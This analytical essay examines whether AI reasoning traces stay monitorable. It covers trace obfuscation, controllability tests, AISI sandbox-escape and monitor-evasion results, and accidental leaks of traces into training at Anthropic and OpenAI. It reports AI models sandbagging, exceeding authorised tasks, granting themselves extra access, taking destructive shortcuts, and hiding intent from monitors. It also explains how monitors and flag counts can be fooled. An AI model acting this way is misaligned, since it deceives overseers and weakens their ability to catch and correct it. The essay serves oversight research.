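Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask idea to the AI model itself. In their set-up, a task has *N* qualities that people care about, such as accuracy and clarity, but an evaluation scores only *K* of them. The AI model divides a fixed amount of effort among all *N*. It behaves as if it were pursuing partly the evaluation's rewards and partly what people want, and a number between 0 and 1 sets the balance.

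Wang and Huang prove that such a model puts less effort than it ideally should into the qualities that nobody scores, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal. The proof is sound on its assumptions, but it compares evaluation with the ideal, not with having no evaluation. The result also depends heavily on the fixed budget. Evaluation can redirect the AI model's effort but can't increase the total, and under the same equations the model would divide its effort ideally if there were no rewards. The theorem therefore leaves out the main benefit of evaluation, which in the developer example was the rise in safety from 1 to 1.4.

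They also prove a result about AI agents that use tools. Each tool brings at least one new quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and about 10% with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

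Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking must therefore get worse without limit doesn't follow, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing may also distort almost nothing. In one case that satisfies their assumptions, all qualities matter equally, the AI model gives unscored qualities half the weight of scored ones, and its output on each quality is the square root of the effort it spends on it. The model achieves about 95% of the ideal result when the evaluation covers half the qualities, and 99.5% when it covers one in a hundred. The conclusion would hold if the few scored qualities carried very large rewards, so for an institution, a narrow score is most dangerous when a great deal depends on it.

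They also state that the AI model over-invests in any scored quality whose reward exceeds its true importance. This rule needs the same kind of correction, because a model with limited effort may neglect such a quality if another is rewarded far more.

The part of *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* closest to obfuscation is what Wang and Huang label a conjecture. They suggest that an AI model games the evaluation as it stands until it reaches some level of capability, then starts spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate. Over some range of capability, a more capable model could then give people worse results. This also assumes that evaluations don't get better at judging models as they become more capable, and Wang and Huang have only a partial argument that the threshold exists.

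### What fewer alarms can mean

A reader of traces can see that alarms have become rarer, but rarely knows how the developer has divided its effort. The earlier cheating example held misbehaviour constant. In practice, training against the trace may also reduce misbehaviour somewhat, which makes the drop in alarms harder to interpret.

In an invented example, an AI model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs. The traces show the misbehaviour in 90 of those runs, and a monitor flags all 90 with no false alarms, so 10 cases go undetected. The developer then trains the model not to produce alarming traces. Misbehaviour falls to 60 runs, but the traces show it in only 12, which the monitor flags. Flags have fallen by 87% and misbehaviour by 40%, while undetected cases have risen from 10 to 48.

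An overseer who assumed the monitor still caught 90% of misbehaviour would estimate that about 13 runs had gone wrong, when 60 had. The chance that an unflagged run conceals misbehaviour has risen from 1 in 91 to about 1 in 21.

Whether the training was worthwhile depends on what the developer does after a flag. If the developer only records flags on a scorecard and nobody stops the flagged runs, the number of harmful runs falls from 100 to 60. If the developer blocks every flagged run in time, the number rises from 10 to 48. With these numbers, the training breaks even when a flag prevents about half the harm from the flagged run. Developers that had better monitoring before the training stand to lose more from it.

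An overseer can't tell from the flags alone which of these changes took place. It would see 12 flags if 13 runs involved misbehaviour and the monitor caught 90% of them, if 60 did and it caught 20%, or if 100 did and it caught 12%. To tell these apart, the overseer needs some cases in which it knows the truth from another source, such as misbehaviour that testers planted or damage discovered later. OpenAI's g-mean² score uses such cases, and the monitor in the example would drop from 0.9 to 0.2 on it.

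### Watching decisions or watching results

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an employer can do worse by observing more, so an overseer may not always benefit from collecting reasoning traces as well as outcomes. In the model, the employer always learns whether an expert's decision succeeded, but may or may not see the decision itself. The expert wants to look able, though nobody, including the expert, knows whether the expert is.

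Prat's worked example can be recast with an adviser who must prepare a firm for a crisis or a period of calm, which are equally likely. Half of advisers are able. An able adviser always recognises a coming crisis but does no better than a coin toss when calm is coming. The others guess in both cases. An adviser who sees signs of a crisis is therefore more likely to be able than one who sees signs of calm.

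Now suppose the firm sees what the adviser prepared for. If advisers followed their own judgment, one who prepared for a crisis that came would have a two-in-three chance of being able. One who prepared for calm and met a crisis could not be able, because an able adviser would have seen it coming. If calm came, the chance would be one in two whichever the adviser had prepared for. Preparing for a crisis can therefore only help an adviser's reputation, so even advisers who see signs of calm do it. Half of the decisions succeed, and because everyone prepares for a crisis, the firm learns nothing about who is able.

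If the firm sees only whether the decision succeeded, the best way for an adviser to look capable is to be right. Advisers therefore follow their own judgment, and decisions succeed five times in eight. The firm gets better decisions and also learns something about the adviser.

The result holds only if one kind of judgment looks much more impressive than the other. If able advisers also recognised calm at least three times in four, they would no longer gain by pretending, and the firm would do better to watch the decisions too. Economists have since looked for such conformity in transcripts of central bank meetings.

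A reasoning trace is more like the adviser's decision than its result, because it shows how an AI model approaches a task before anyone knows the outcome. A regulator that ranked developers by their traces would teach them how a safe model is supposed to sound. An AI model that openly considers a shortcut and then rejects it has done nothing wrong, but a cautious developer might train it to stop mentioning the shortcut. The regulator would then lose information even though nobody had misbehaved. However, Prat's model does not include obfuscation. The firm sees the adviser's real decision, and reputation changes the decision itself. Prat's model therefore supports the claim that developers respond to scrutiny by conforming, but it does not address whether AI models then hide what they do.

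Prat also finds that the two kinds of observation work best together. The more likely the employer is to see the results, the more of the decision it can safely watch, because an expert who pretends risks a visible failure. Prat infers that nobody should reveal an intention to act before the action's consequences are known. AI oversight can't easily follow this rule. Some of the misbehaviour that regulators most want traces to reveal, such as a bug that a model has deliberately hidden in code, may have no visible result for years, and a monitor meant to prevent harm has to act before the harm occurs. The monitor could still act on a trace immediately while regulators waited to judge the developer until they knew more about the results.

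Two of Prat's assumptions fit AI developers imperfectly. Prat assumes that the employer can't sign a long-term contract that pays by results, but a regulator may be able to fine a company for harm years later, which would give the company a reason to be right as well as to look right. Prat also assumes that experts don't know their own ability, whereas developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. Prat reports that in a version of the model where experts have some idea of their ability, the pull towards conformity is weaker but the main results hold.

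## Tests on models: how informative reasoning traces are and what changes them

Link C is the claim that AI models respond to pressure for clean-looking traces by hiding their intent instead of dropping it. Economic models of human advisers can't settle this, so researchers have to test AI models directly. A useful test needs a record of what the model did that doesn't come from its trace, because otherwise a model that cheats without mentioning it looks the same as an honest one. It also needs a way to tell why traces changed. Researchers have become fairly good at establishing what a model did. Explaining why traces changed is harder, because they became less informative during 2026 for several reasons other than rewards for clean ones.

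### Measuring what a trace reveals

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In these evaluations, a trace only has to let a monitor predict a chosen property of the model's actions, such as whether the model is cheating. It doesn't have to be a faithful record of everything the model computed.

To score a monitor, testers must already know the right answer. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to get it:

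| Kind of test | How testers know the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They run the model with and without one change to its prompt, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from that change | Testers warn the model that nobody will deploy it if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and its answers get worse |
| Process | The task has only a few valid solutions, so a correct answer implies that the model used one of them | A mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems |
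| Outcome-property | The result settles the question | A coding task is impossible but all its tests pass, so the model must have subverted the tests |

Intervention tests reveal the most about motive because the monitor has to identify why the behaviour changed, not just that it did. As a necessary control, researchers tell the monitor that the model received the warning in every run, even when it didn't, so the monitor can rely only on differences in what the model wrote or did. The tests are also noisy, because when the warning barely affects the model, random variation between runs can look like an effect. Guan and colleagues added a filter to reduce this problem when they released most of their datasets in April 2026.

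The score is g-mean², the product of the monitor's success rates on misbehaving and harmless runs. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan and colleagues chose it over the more common F1, which combines the share of misbehaviour caught with the share of flags that are correct, because F1 depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of both misbehaving and harmless runs. If half of all runs involve misbehaviour, its F1 is 0.99. If only one run in 100 does, its F1 is about 0.66, because half of its flags are false alarms. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. Any test of link C needs a score that doesn't depend on the rate of misbehaviour, because a score that mixes how often a model misbehaves with how much it writes about it can't distinguish obfuscation from better behaviour.

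Guan and colleagues then varied what the monitor could read. A monitor that saw only the trace did far better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything generally did best. Giving the monitor more computing power helped more when it could read the trace. When the monitor saw only actions, or when traces were short, monitorability was so low that Guan and colleagues doubted anyone could rely on it to use future systems safely.

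Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore make monitoring easier by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer over a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model can perform as well as the larger one, but it uses more computing power overall, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also made monitoring easier in preliminary tests. Most of the benefit came from the new trace the model wrote while preparing its reply, and much less from the reply itself.

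Monitorability varied, and it was very low on Scruples, a test of whether traces show a model reasoning about pleasing the user. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three outside models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but OpenAI had designed the tests and supplied the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking. The score depends on the monitor as well as the model being tested, so GPT-5 Thinking may have been better able to follow the traces of related models. A regulator ranking developers by monitorability would have to account for this, perhaps by using several monitors from different companies.

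Testers also need examples of misbehaviour to evaluate a monitor, and a model that rarely cheats provides few. Guan and colleagues dropped some evaluations from their comparisons for this reason. Testers can instead use neutral tests, such as whether a monitor can identify the theorem a model used. In the models Guan and colleagues examined, scores on neutral tests correlated to some degree with scores on misbehaviour, but OpenAI regards it as an open question whether neutral tests predict failures in real use.

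Part of *Monitoring Monitorability* bears directly on link C. Guan and colleagues made simple attempts to degrade traces by rewarding models for how the traces looked, and their evaluations detected the damage. This agrees with the core laboratory finding that penalising visible bad intent can hide the intent without removing it. It is also mildly good news for auditors, because a test with known answers can catch at least crude obfuscation. Pressure that a developer applies by accident over a long training run might leave subtler damage.

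METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already argued in August 2025 that incomplete traces can be very useful. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* responded to experiments in which researchers slipped a hint into a question and the model used it without mentioning it. Many of those hints were so simple that the model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints hard enough to require working, the traces almost always showed the model using them. That fits the structural argument for reading traces, since a model has to write out a long calculation to complete it. It also means that traces are reassuring only as long as dangerous actions take more reasoning than a model can do without writing.

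### Controlling the trace on request

A model that can choose what to put in its trace could leave out anything a monitor would flag. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that test this ability. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark, in areas such as science or software repair, with one instruction about the trace. The model might have to avoid a keyword, write only in lower case or add a given word to the end of every sentence. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

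Across 13 reasoning models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's 15.4% maximum covers "current" frontier models, which may exclude that older model. The models often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the rule and then broke it again, so they hadn't misunderstood the instructions. They followed similar instructions much better in their final answers, where The Decoder reports scores between 37.8% and 69.3%, so the difficulty was specific to controlling the trace.

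Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling a model that somebody was monitoring it raised its score by up to four percentage points. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. It concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, but said nobody understood why the scores were so low or knew whether they would stay low. It promised to report the measure in future system cards as an early warning.

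The warning came within months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the figures from the GPT-6 Astra system card for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score of 0.3% isn't directly comparable, because it came from traces of 10,000 characters, roughly 2,500 tokens, where control is harder. Length can't explain the large rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra, because both were measured on traces in the same range of lengths.

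Even so, controllability is only a proxy for what overseers care about. CoT-Control tests whether a model can follow a harmless instruction from a user, such as avoiding a keyword. Link C is about a model that, without being asked, keeps its reasons for misbehaving out of the trace in a way that fools a monitor. A model could do well on CoT-Control and show no tendency to hide its reasons unprompted. It could also avoid a word as instructed while still making its plan obvious in other words. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI's later research found that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors.

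Low controllability doesn't guarantee that a reasoning trace can be monitored. OpenAI points out that direct optimisation pressure on the trace could still reduce monitorability. A model that can't leave out a word on request might still stop writing about cheating after thousands of training runs that penalised it for doing so. A model might also need so little written reasoning that its trace contains nothing it would have to hide.

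Astra's score does make link C more plausible, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. A penalty on alarming text is more likely to reinforce omission in a model that can already leave things out of its trace than in one that almost never can.

### Fewer flags from a less monitorable model

Direct tests of Astra's monitorability are consistent with its controllability score. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information when it misbehaves than earlier models' traces did. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that its trace was being monitored, according to Financial Express. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only actions and no written reasoning. Monitorability fell further when researchers explicitly told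 the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has since disclosed that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the blogger thezvi.

Astra also looked better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a measure that a scorecard might well use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced roughly half as many higher-severity misalignment flags. Astra may have behaved better, but flags would also halve if the monitor were half as likely to catch misalignment. Nothing in the published figures suggests that the monitor became that much worse, and it may have seen more than the reasoning traces.

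A model that is harder to monitor on average can still reveal bad behaviour in its reasoning trace, as Astra did in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI used simulated cybersecurity exercises to test whether the model would go beyond its authorised task. Astra completed an attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It often acknowledged the limits of the task in its trace and then exceeded them. It went beyond its task substantially less often when testers stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

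Auditors face a separate difficulty if a model's traces change when it has information about the monitor. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. An auditor might then see traces that differ from those in ordinary use, even if the developer did nothing to prepare the model for the audit.

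### Other reasons for traces to reveal less

OpenAI's own research suggests that if a model's traces become less informative after regulators start paying attention to them, several things other than the regulators could be the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, November 2026) examines how each stage of development affects two proxies for monitorability: controllability, and how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning.

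Better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without writing out their steps. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and developers track it with perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to oversight. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also reports that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause, but it is consistent with the OpenAI researchers' finding.

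Some architecture changes had a similar effect. OpenAI recently changed its design to let a model do more work before it writes each token, which seems to make the model more capable, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. A company could therefore adopt such a design without caring how its traces look.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two large training runs in 2025 and saw it rise early, then stay about the same. In the CoT-Control research, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right, cut a small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. Yet Pachocki and the other researchers report that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. These results don't strictly contradict one another, because they concern different measures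 and different models, and the small model trained only on mathematics. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might do harm.

Training on text generated by other models can also increase controllability. This effect is harder to distinguish from the effect of rewarding clean traces, because someone has to choose which generated examples to keep. If a developer discards examples with alarming traces, that is the kind of data filtering through which an outside score could affect training.

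OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. If it has kept that commitment, direct rewards for clean text can't explain Astra's decline, though indirect pressure still could. Outsiders can't check this, but published data could help them narrow the possibilities. draganover wants every leading developer to do as OpenAI has done and publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning. If two models had similar perplexity and similar designs but one wrote far less revealing traces, pressure on the trace would become a more likely explanation.

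### What the British tests found

AISI looked for the same changes across developers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition-level student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. If the same holds outside mathematics, which is uncertain, monitoring can no longer rely on a moderately complex plan leaving a written record.

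AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

In a different kind of experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unidentified model codenamed DERWENT, the newest that AISI tested, reached 32%.

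This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Most importantly for link C, the monitor never read the model's reasoning, so the result isn't evidence that traces have become less honest. If anything, it makes traces more valuable, because the main alternative to reading them is also getting weaker.

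AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

Developers might be able to reverse some of the damage on purpose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

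*I*(trace; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | trace)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the last term is the uncertainty about the output that remains after reading the trace. Even a well-written trace gives no information about the output if it would look the same whatever the model was about to do.

The earlier example of a model that cheated on 10 of 100 tasks shows how this differs from a reward for cleanliness. Suppose the only question is whether the output involves a cheat. When the trace revealed 8 of the 10 cheats, it carried about 0.33 bits of information about the answer. After the model was trained against the trace, the trace revealed only 2 cheats, and the information fell to about 0.07 bits. The same change would have raised a cleanliness score, so the two scores would give the developer opposite incentives.

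Bakker and Anwar's method needs no labels marking which outputs are bad. It also needs no monitor, which matters because a model can learn to satisfy a particular one. They tried the method on three models whose traces had lost information for different reasons, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged traces, the extra training made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and the traces more relevant to the final answers.

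The most interesting result for link C is that the model trained against a monitor recovered, which suggests that obfuscation is not necessarily permanent. It also means institutions can ask for a higher monitorability score, which is better than asking for clean traces because developers now have an honest way to earn one.

Mutual information also has gaps. A trace could describe the code a model is about to write in enough detail to predict the output very well, yet not mention that one line is a deliberate bug. In principle, a trace could also carry the information in a form that another model can use but a person can't read. If a scorecard rewarded this measure heavily, developers would have reason to find such gaps. Researchers also chose the three damaged models for study, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on a frontier model whose traces have become less informative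 for several reasons at once.

### Poor work that a monitor could miss

OpenAI's tests of Astra also found examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, according to Financial Express. Sandbagging is hard to catch in a single run because a model that fails a difficult task on purpose looks much like one that fails because it lacks the ability, unless its trace shows the intent. A monitor looking for sabotage might not notice a lack of effort.

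An auditor could compare results instead. Suppose, in an invented example, that testers give a model the same kind of coding task under two descriptions, one of which presents the work as safety research. The model completes 20% of the graded items under that description and 30% under the other. The gap would suggest that the description affects the quality of the work, even if every trace looked clean. It would not show that link C was the cause, because a model might do poor work without saying so even if no one had penalised its traces.

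For such a comparison, an auditor would need roughly 300 independent graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would need more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

### Experiments without a regulator

No regulator or auditor supplied the pressure in any of these tests. Where researchers put pressure on traces, they chose its form and strength themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring monitorability during training and before deployment. This lets the company see how its own decisions affect the traces, but those decisions are not a response to an experimenter acting as a regulator. AISI, a government research organisation, measured models as developers supplied them.

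A direct test would split matched copies of one model into three groups. An outside score for clean traces would influence training choices in the first group, and an outside score for monitorability would influence them in the second. The third group would have no outside score. The researchers would then count misbehaviour in all three groups without relying on the traces, and check how much of it a monitor could find.

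## Developers' conduct: how companies respond to exposure and to scores

Link B is the claim that developers respond to outside judgement by making their models' traces look clean. Nobody has run the three-group experiment that would test this, so the evidence has to come from what companies have done. Anthropic and OpenAI have both put training pressure on their models' traces, mostly by mistake, and then disclosed it publicly. The best evidence of how developers treat a public score comes from a chatbot ranking unrelated to safety.

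### Claude Opus 4 and METR's questions

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4, released that May, might commit sabotage. Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had put some optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of Opus 4 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The pressure had probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information in their traces, and Anthropic thought the training might have made the traces less faithful in other ways. It gave METR further details but didn't publish them, so other outsiders don't know which tasks the pressure affected or how strong it was.

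Anthropic had no strict policy against training pressure on reasoning traces, and it admitted to "internal miscommunications" about the subject. These became clear only when METR, which was reviewing drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, asked how much this pressure could have affected the traces. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read unredacted drafts, asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions and interviewed key employees.

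METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low but thought Anthropic had placed too much weight on the model's reasoning traces. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might be able to hide a bad goal because it didn't need to write the goal down, especially after training pressure on its traces.

Anthropic said it had moved away from the practice in its next models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that it could rely somewhat more on traces. It credited METR with speeding up some of the changes. Here an overseer's attention changed how a developer treated its traces, but in the opposite direction from link B. METR had asked what Anthropic was doing to the traces, and Anthropic couldn't have answered that by showing it clean ones.

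### The leaks of 2026

The later cases were technical errors. Redwood Research describes one reported in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in which traces leaked into the training signal in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed a much larger leak in Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task), the code that calculated the reward could read the trace. The leak occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the trace was visible to a preference model, which is trained to score responses roughly as people would. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not say when the error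 began, but it had evidently gone unnoticed while the company trained several models.

Anthropic then found more leaks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes these estimates from the company's August report:

| Model | Share of training episodes with leaked traces |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
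| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The August figures count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%. thezvi treats them all as lower bounds. Anthropic also admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone and then found more. According to the investor site Webull, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

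### Whether the leaks did any damage

Redwood Research argued in its critique that the Mythos leak significantly reduced confidence that the model's traces would reveal an intent to misbehave. It was more worried that the error had recurred across models. It guessed that many teams had been building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping traces out of the reward. It estimated that someone could have noticed the error in the earlier models with a few hours' work, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors. Redwood Research acknowledged that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on traces in its safety arguments, so protecting them hadn't been a top priority.

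One reader of the critique objected that the leak may have had no effect, because the reward for a task like filling in a spreadsheet should depend on the spreadsheet and not on what the model wrote beforehand. The reply was that an AI grader often works from general standards of conduct, and would mark a model down for saying it planned to break them. Even a grader told to judge only whether the model completed the task might penalise a trace that mentioned cheating.

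Both sides could be right about different tasks. A program that checks only the finished file gives the same reward whatever the trace contains, but if a preference model reads the whole transcript, its score could easily depend on the trace. Anthropic confirmed that preference models were sometimes given traces but didn't say how often, so the share of episodes in which the trace influenced the reward could be anything from almost none to the full 8%.

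Tests of Mythos Preview are also inconclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long traces, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The leak may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessor, which could have raised its score without any leak. To separate the two causes, Anthropic would need to compare it with a copy trained without the leak. In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, on thezvi's reading, the company believed that the leaks had substantially damaged monitorability, although it saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful.

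Redwood Research suspected that these accidents weren't the main reason Anthropic's models seemed to write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and put more weight on spillover from training on final answers. It also congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning traces out of training.

OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a tool to detect training on reasoning traces, run it on past training runs and found that some AI graders had been reading the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* puts the affected share for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 1.5% of training attempts.

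OpenAI had evidence that the damage was small. Giving the graders access to the traces made no easily measured difference to the rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability. Redwood Research said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

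The remaining worry is that training could suppress rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. The penalty would fall on about 15 of every million attempts (the review gives 150 because of an arithmetic error). Frontier training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the desire, while ordinary monitorability tests showed no change. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed admissions of this kind at roughly 3%. It couldn't be more precise, partly because companies keep the size of their training runs secret.

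### Mistakes and motives

Failures of engineering and communication exposed reasoning traces to the reward signal. Nothing in these disclosures suggests that anyone did this to please an auditor or regulator, so the leaks aren't evidence that developers respond to outside scores by cleaning up traces.

Unnoticed leaks make link B harder to test, because a leak, like a regulator's score, could make a company's traces look cleaner. A score could also make leaks last longer, because a company that earns credit for clean traces has less reason to look for an error that is improving its results.

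Some of the pressure did involve a choice by Anthropic, which used filters that could read reasoning traces to select transcripts from earlier models for Mythos Preview to imitate. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models might therefore inherit a habit of leaving things out even after the original pressure had stopped.

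Readers outside the company may have contributed to that original pressure. Anthropic showed users the full traces of Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the two models in the pilot report, and Korbak and colleagues had warned that showing traces to users could lead a developer to clean them up. It is only a guess that this motivated Anthropic.

Anthropic has also tried to correct bad behaviour without encouraging concealment. When staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, it sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive shortcuts to finish a job. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and rewarded the model only for avoiding it, not for completing the task, so cheating unnoticed would have earned nothing extra. In some of these tasks, the model took over after the misbehaviour had happened, to teach it to admit what had gone wrong. Anthropic also kept its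 main audits and monitors out of training so that they could still serve as an independent check.

### The cost of disclosure

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the companies responsible, which drew criticism after disclosing them. Redwood Research wrote in a title that Anthropic's conduct demonstrated "inadequate processes". The Next Web covered another failure from the August report, unrelated to traces, under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that had made the same mistakes but published nothing would have avoided both.

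A scorecard that deducted points for each reported incident would make this worse. OpenAI found its problem only after building a tool to look for it, so a company that never looked would have nothing to report and would score better.

Still, both companies disclosed the leaks, even though outsiders had no practical way to discover them. That counts against a simple version of link B in which developers do whatever makes them look safest. Critics also gave the companies some credit. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its transparency, and thezvi, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, came to regard the August one as mildly good news because Anthropic had revealed so much voluntarily.

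However, two candid developers aren't enough to show how common candour is, because the evidence doesn't include companies that kept quiet. Anthropic also wrote its 2026 reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so it had decided to publish something before the bad news emerged, even if it chose to include these details afterwards.

Readers of a disclosure also have to rely on the company's word. Redwood Research saw OpenAI's findings before publication and asked for missing information, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still judged that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

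### What companies train on and what users see

The leading American developers now say they try to avoid putting direct training pressure on reasoning traces. Anthropic had no strict rule in 2025, but it said in its April 2026 update that it did not train against monitors that read traces, apart from the filters and the leaks. OpenAI has made a similar commitment about its frontier reasoning models. Neither policy prevents indirect pressure, such as spillover from training on answers.

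OpenAI links this policy to its decision to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model, o1, OpenAI said monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered. It therefore couldn't train the trace to follow company policy or suit users' preferences, and it didn't want users to see an unaligned trace. OpenAI also gave competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the trace.

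Anthropic likewise gives users automatic summaries, and in 2025 Google replaced the fuller traces it had shown for Gemini with summaries. Summaries remove some of the pressure for the trace itself to look clean, but they give users a less reliable version of it.

By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone read the full traces of its model R1. According to its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rewarded the model for keeping each trace in one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the traces easier for people to read. In a later stage of training, the company judged both the trace and the answer for harmful content.

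DeepSeek comes closer to link B than Anthropic or OpenAI. It deliberately trained its traces to suit readers and applied a harmlessness reward directly to them. However, it wasn't responding to a safety score, and making text readable doesn't amount to hiding intent. Together, the cases fit the prediction that showing traces to the public encourages developers to polish them, but with so few companies the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

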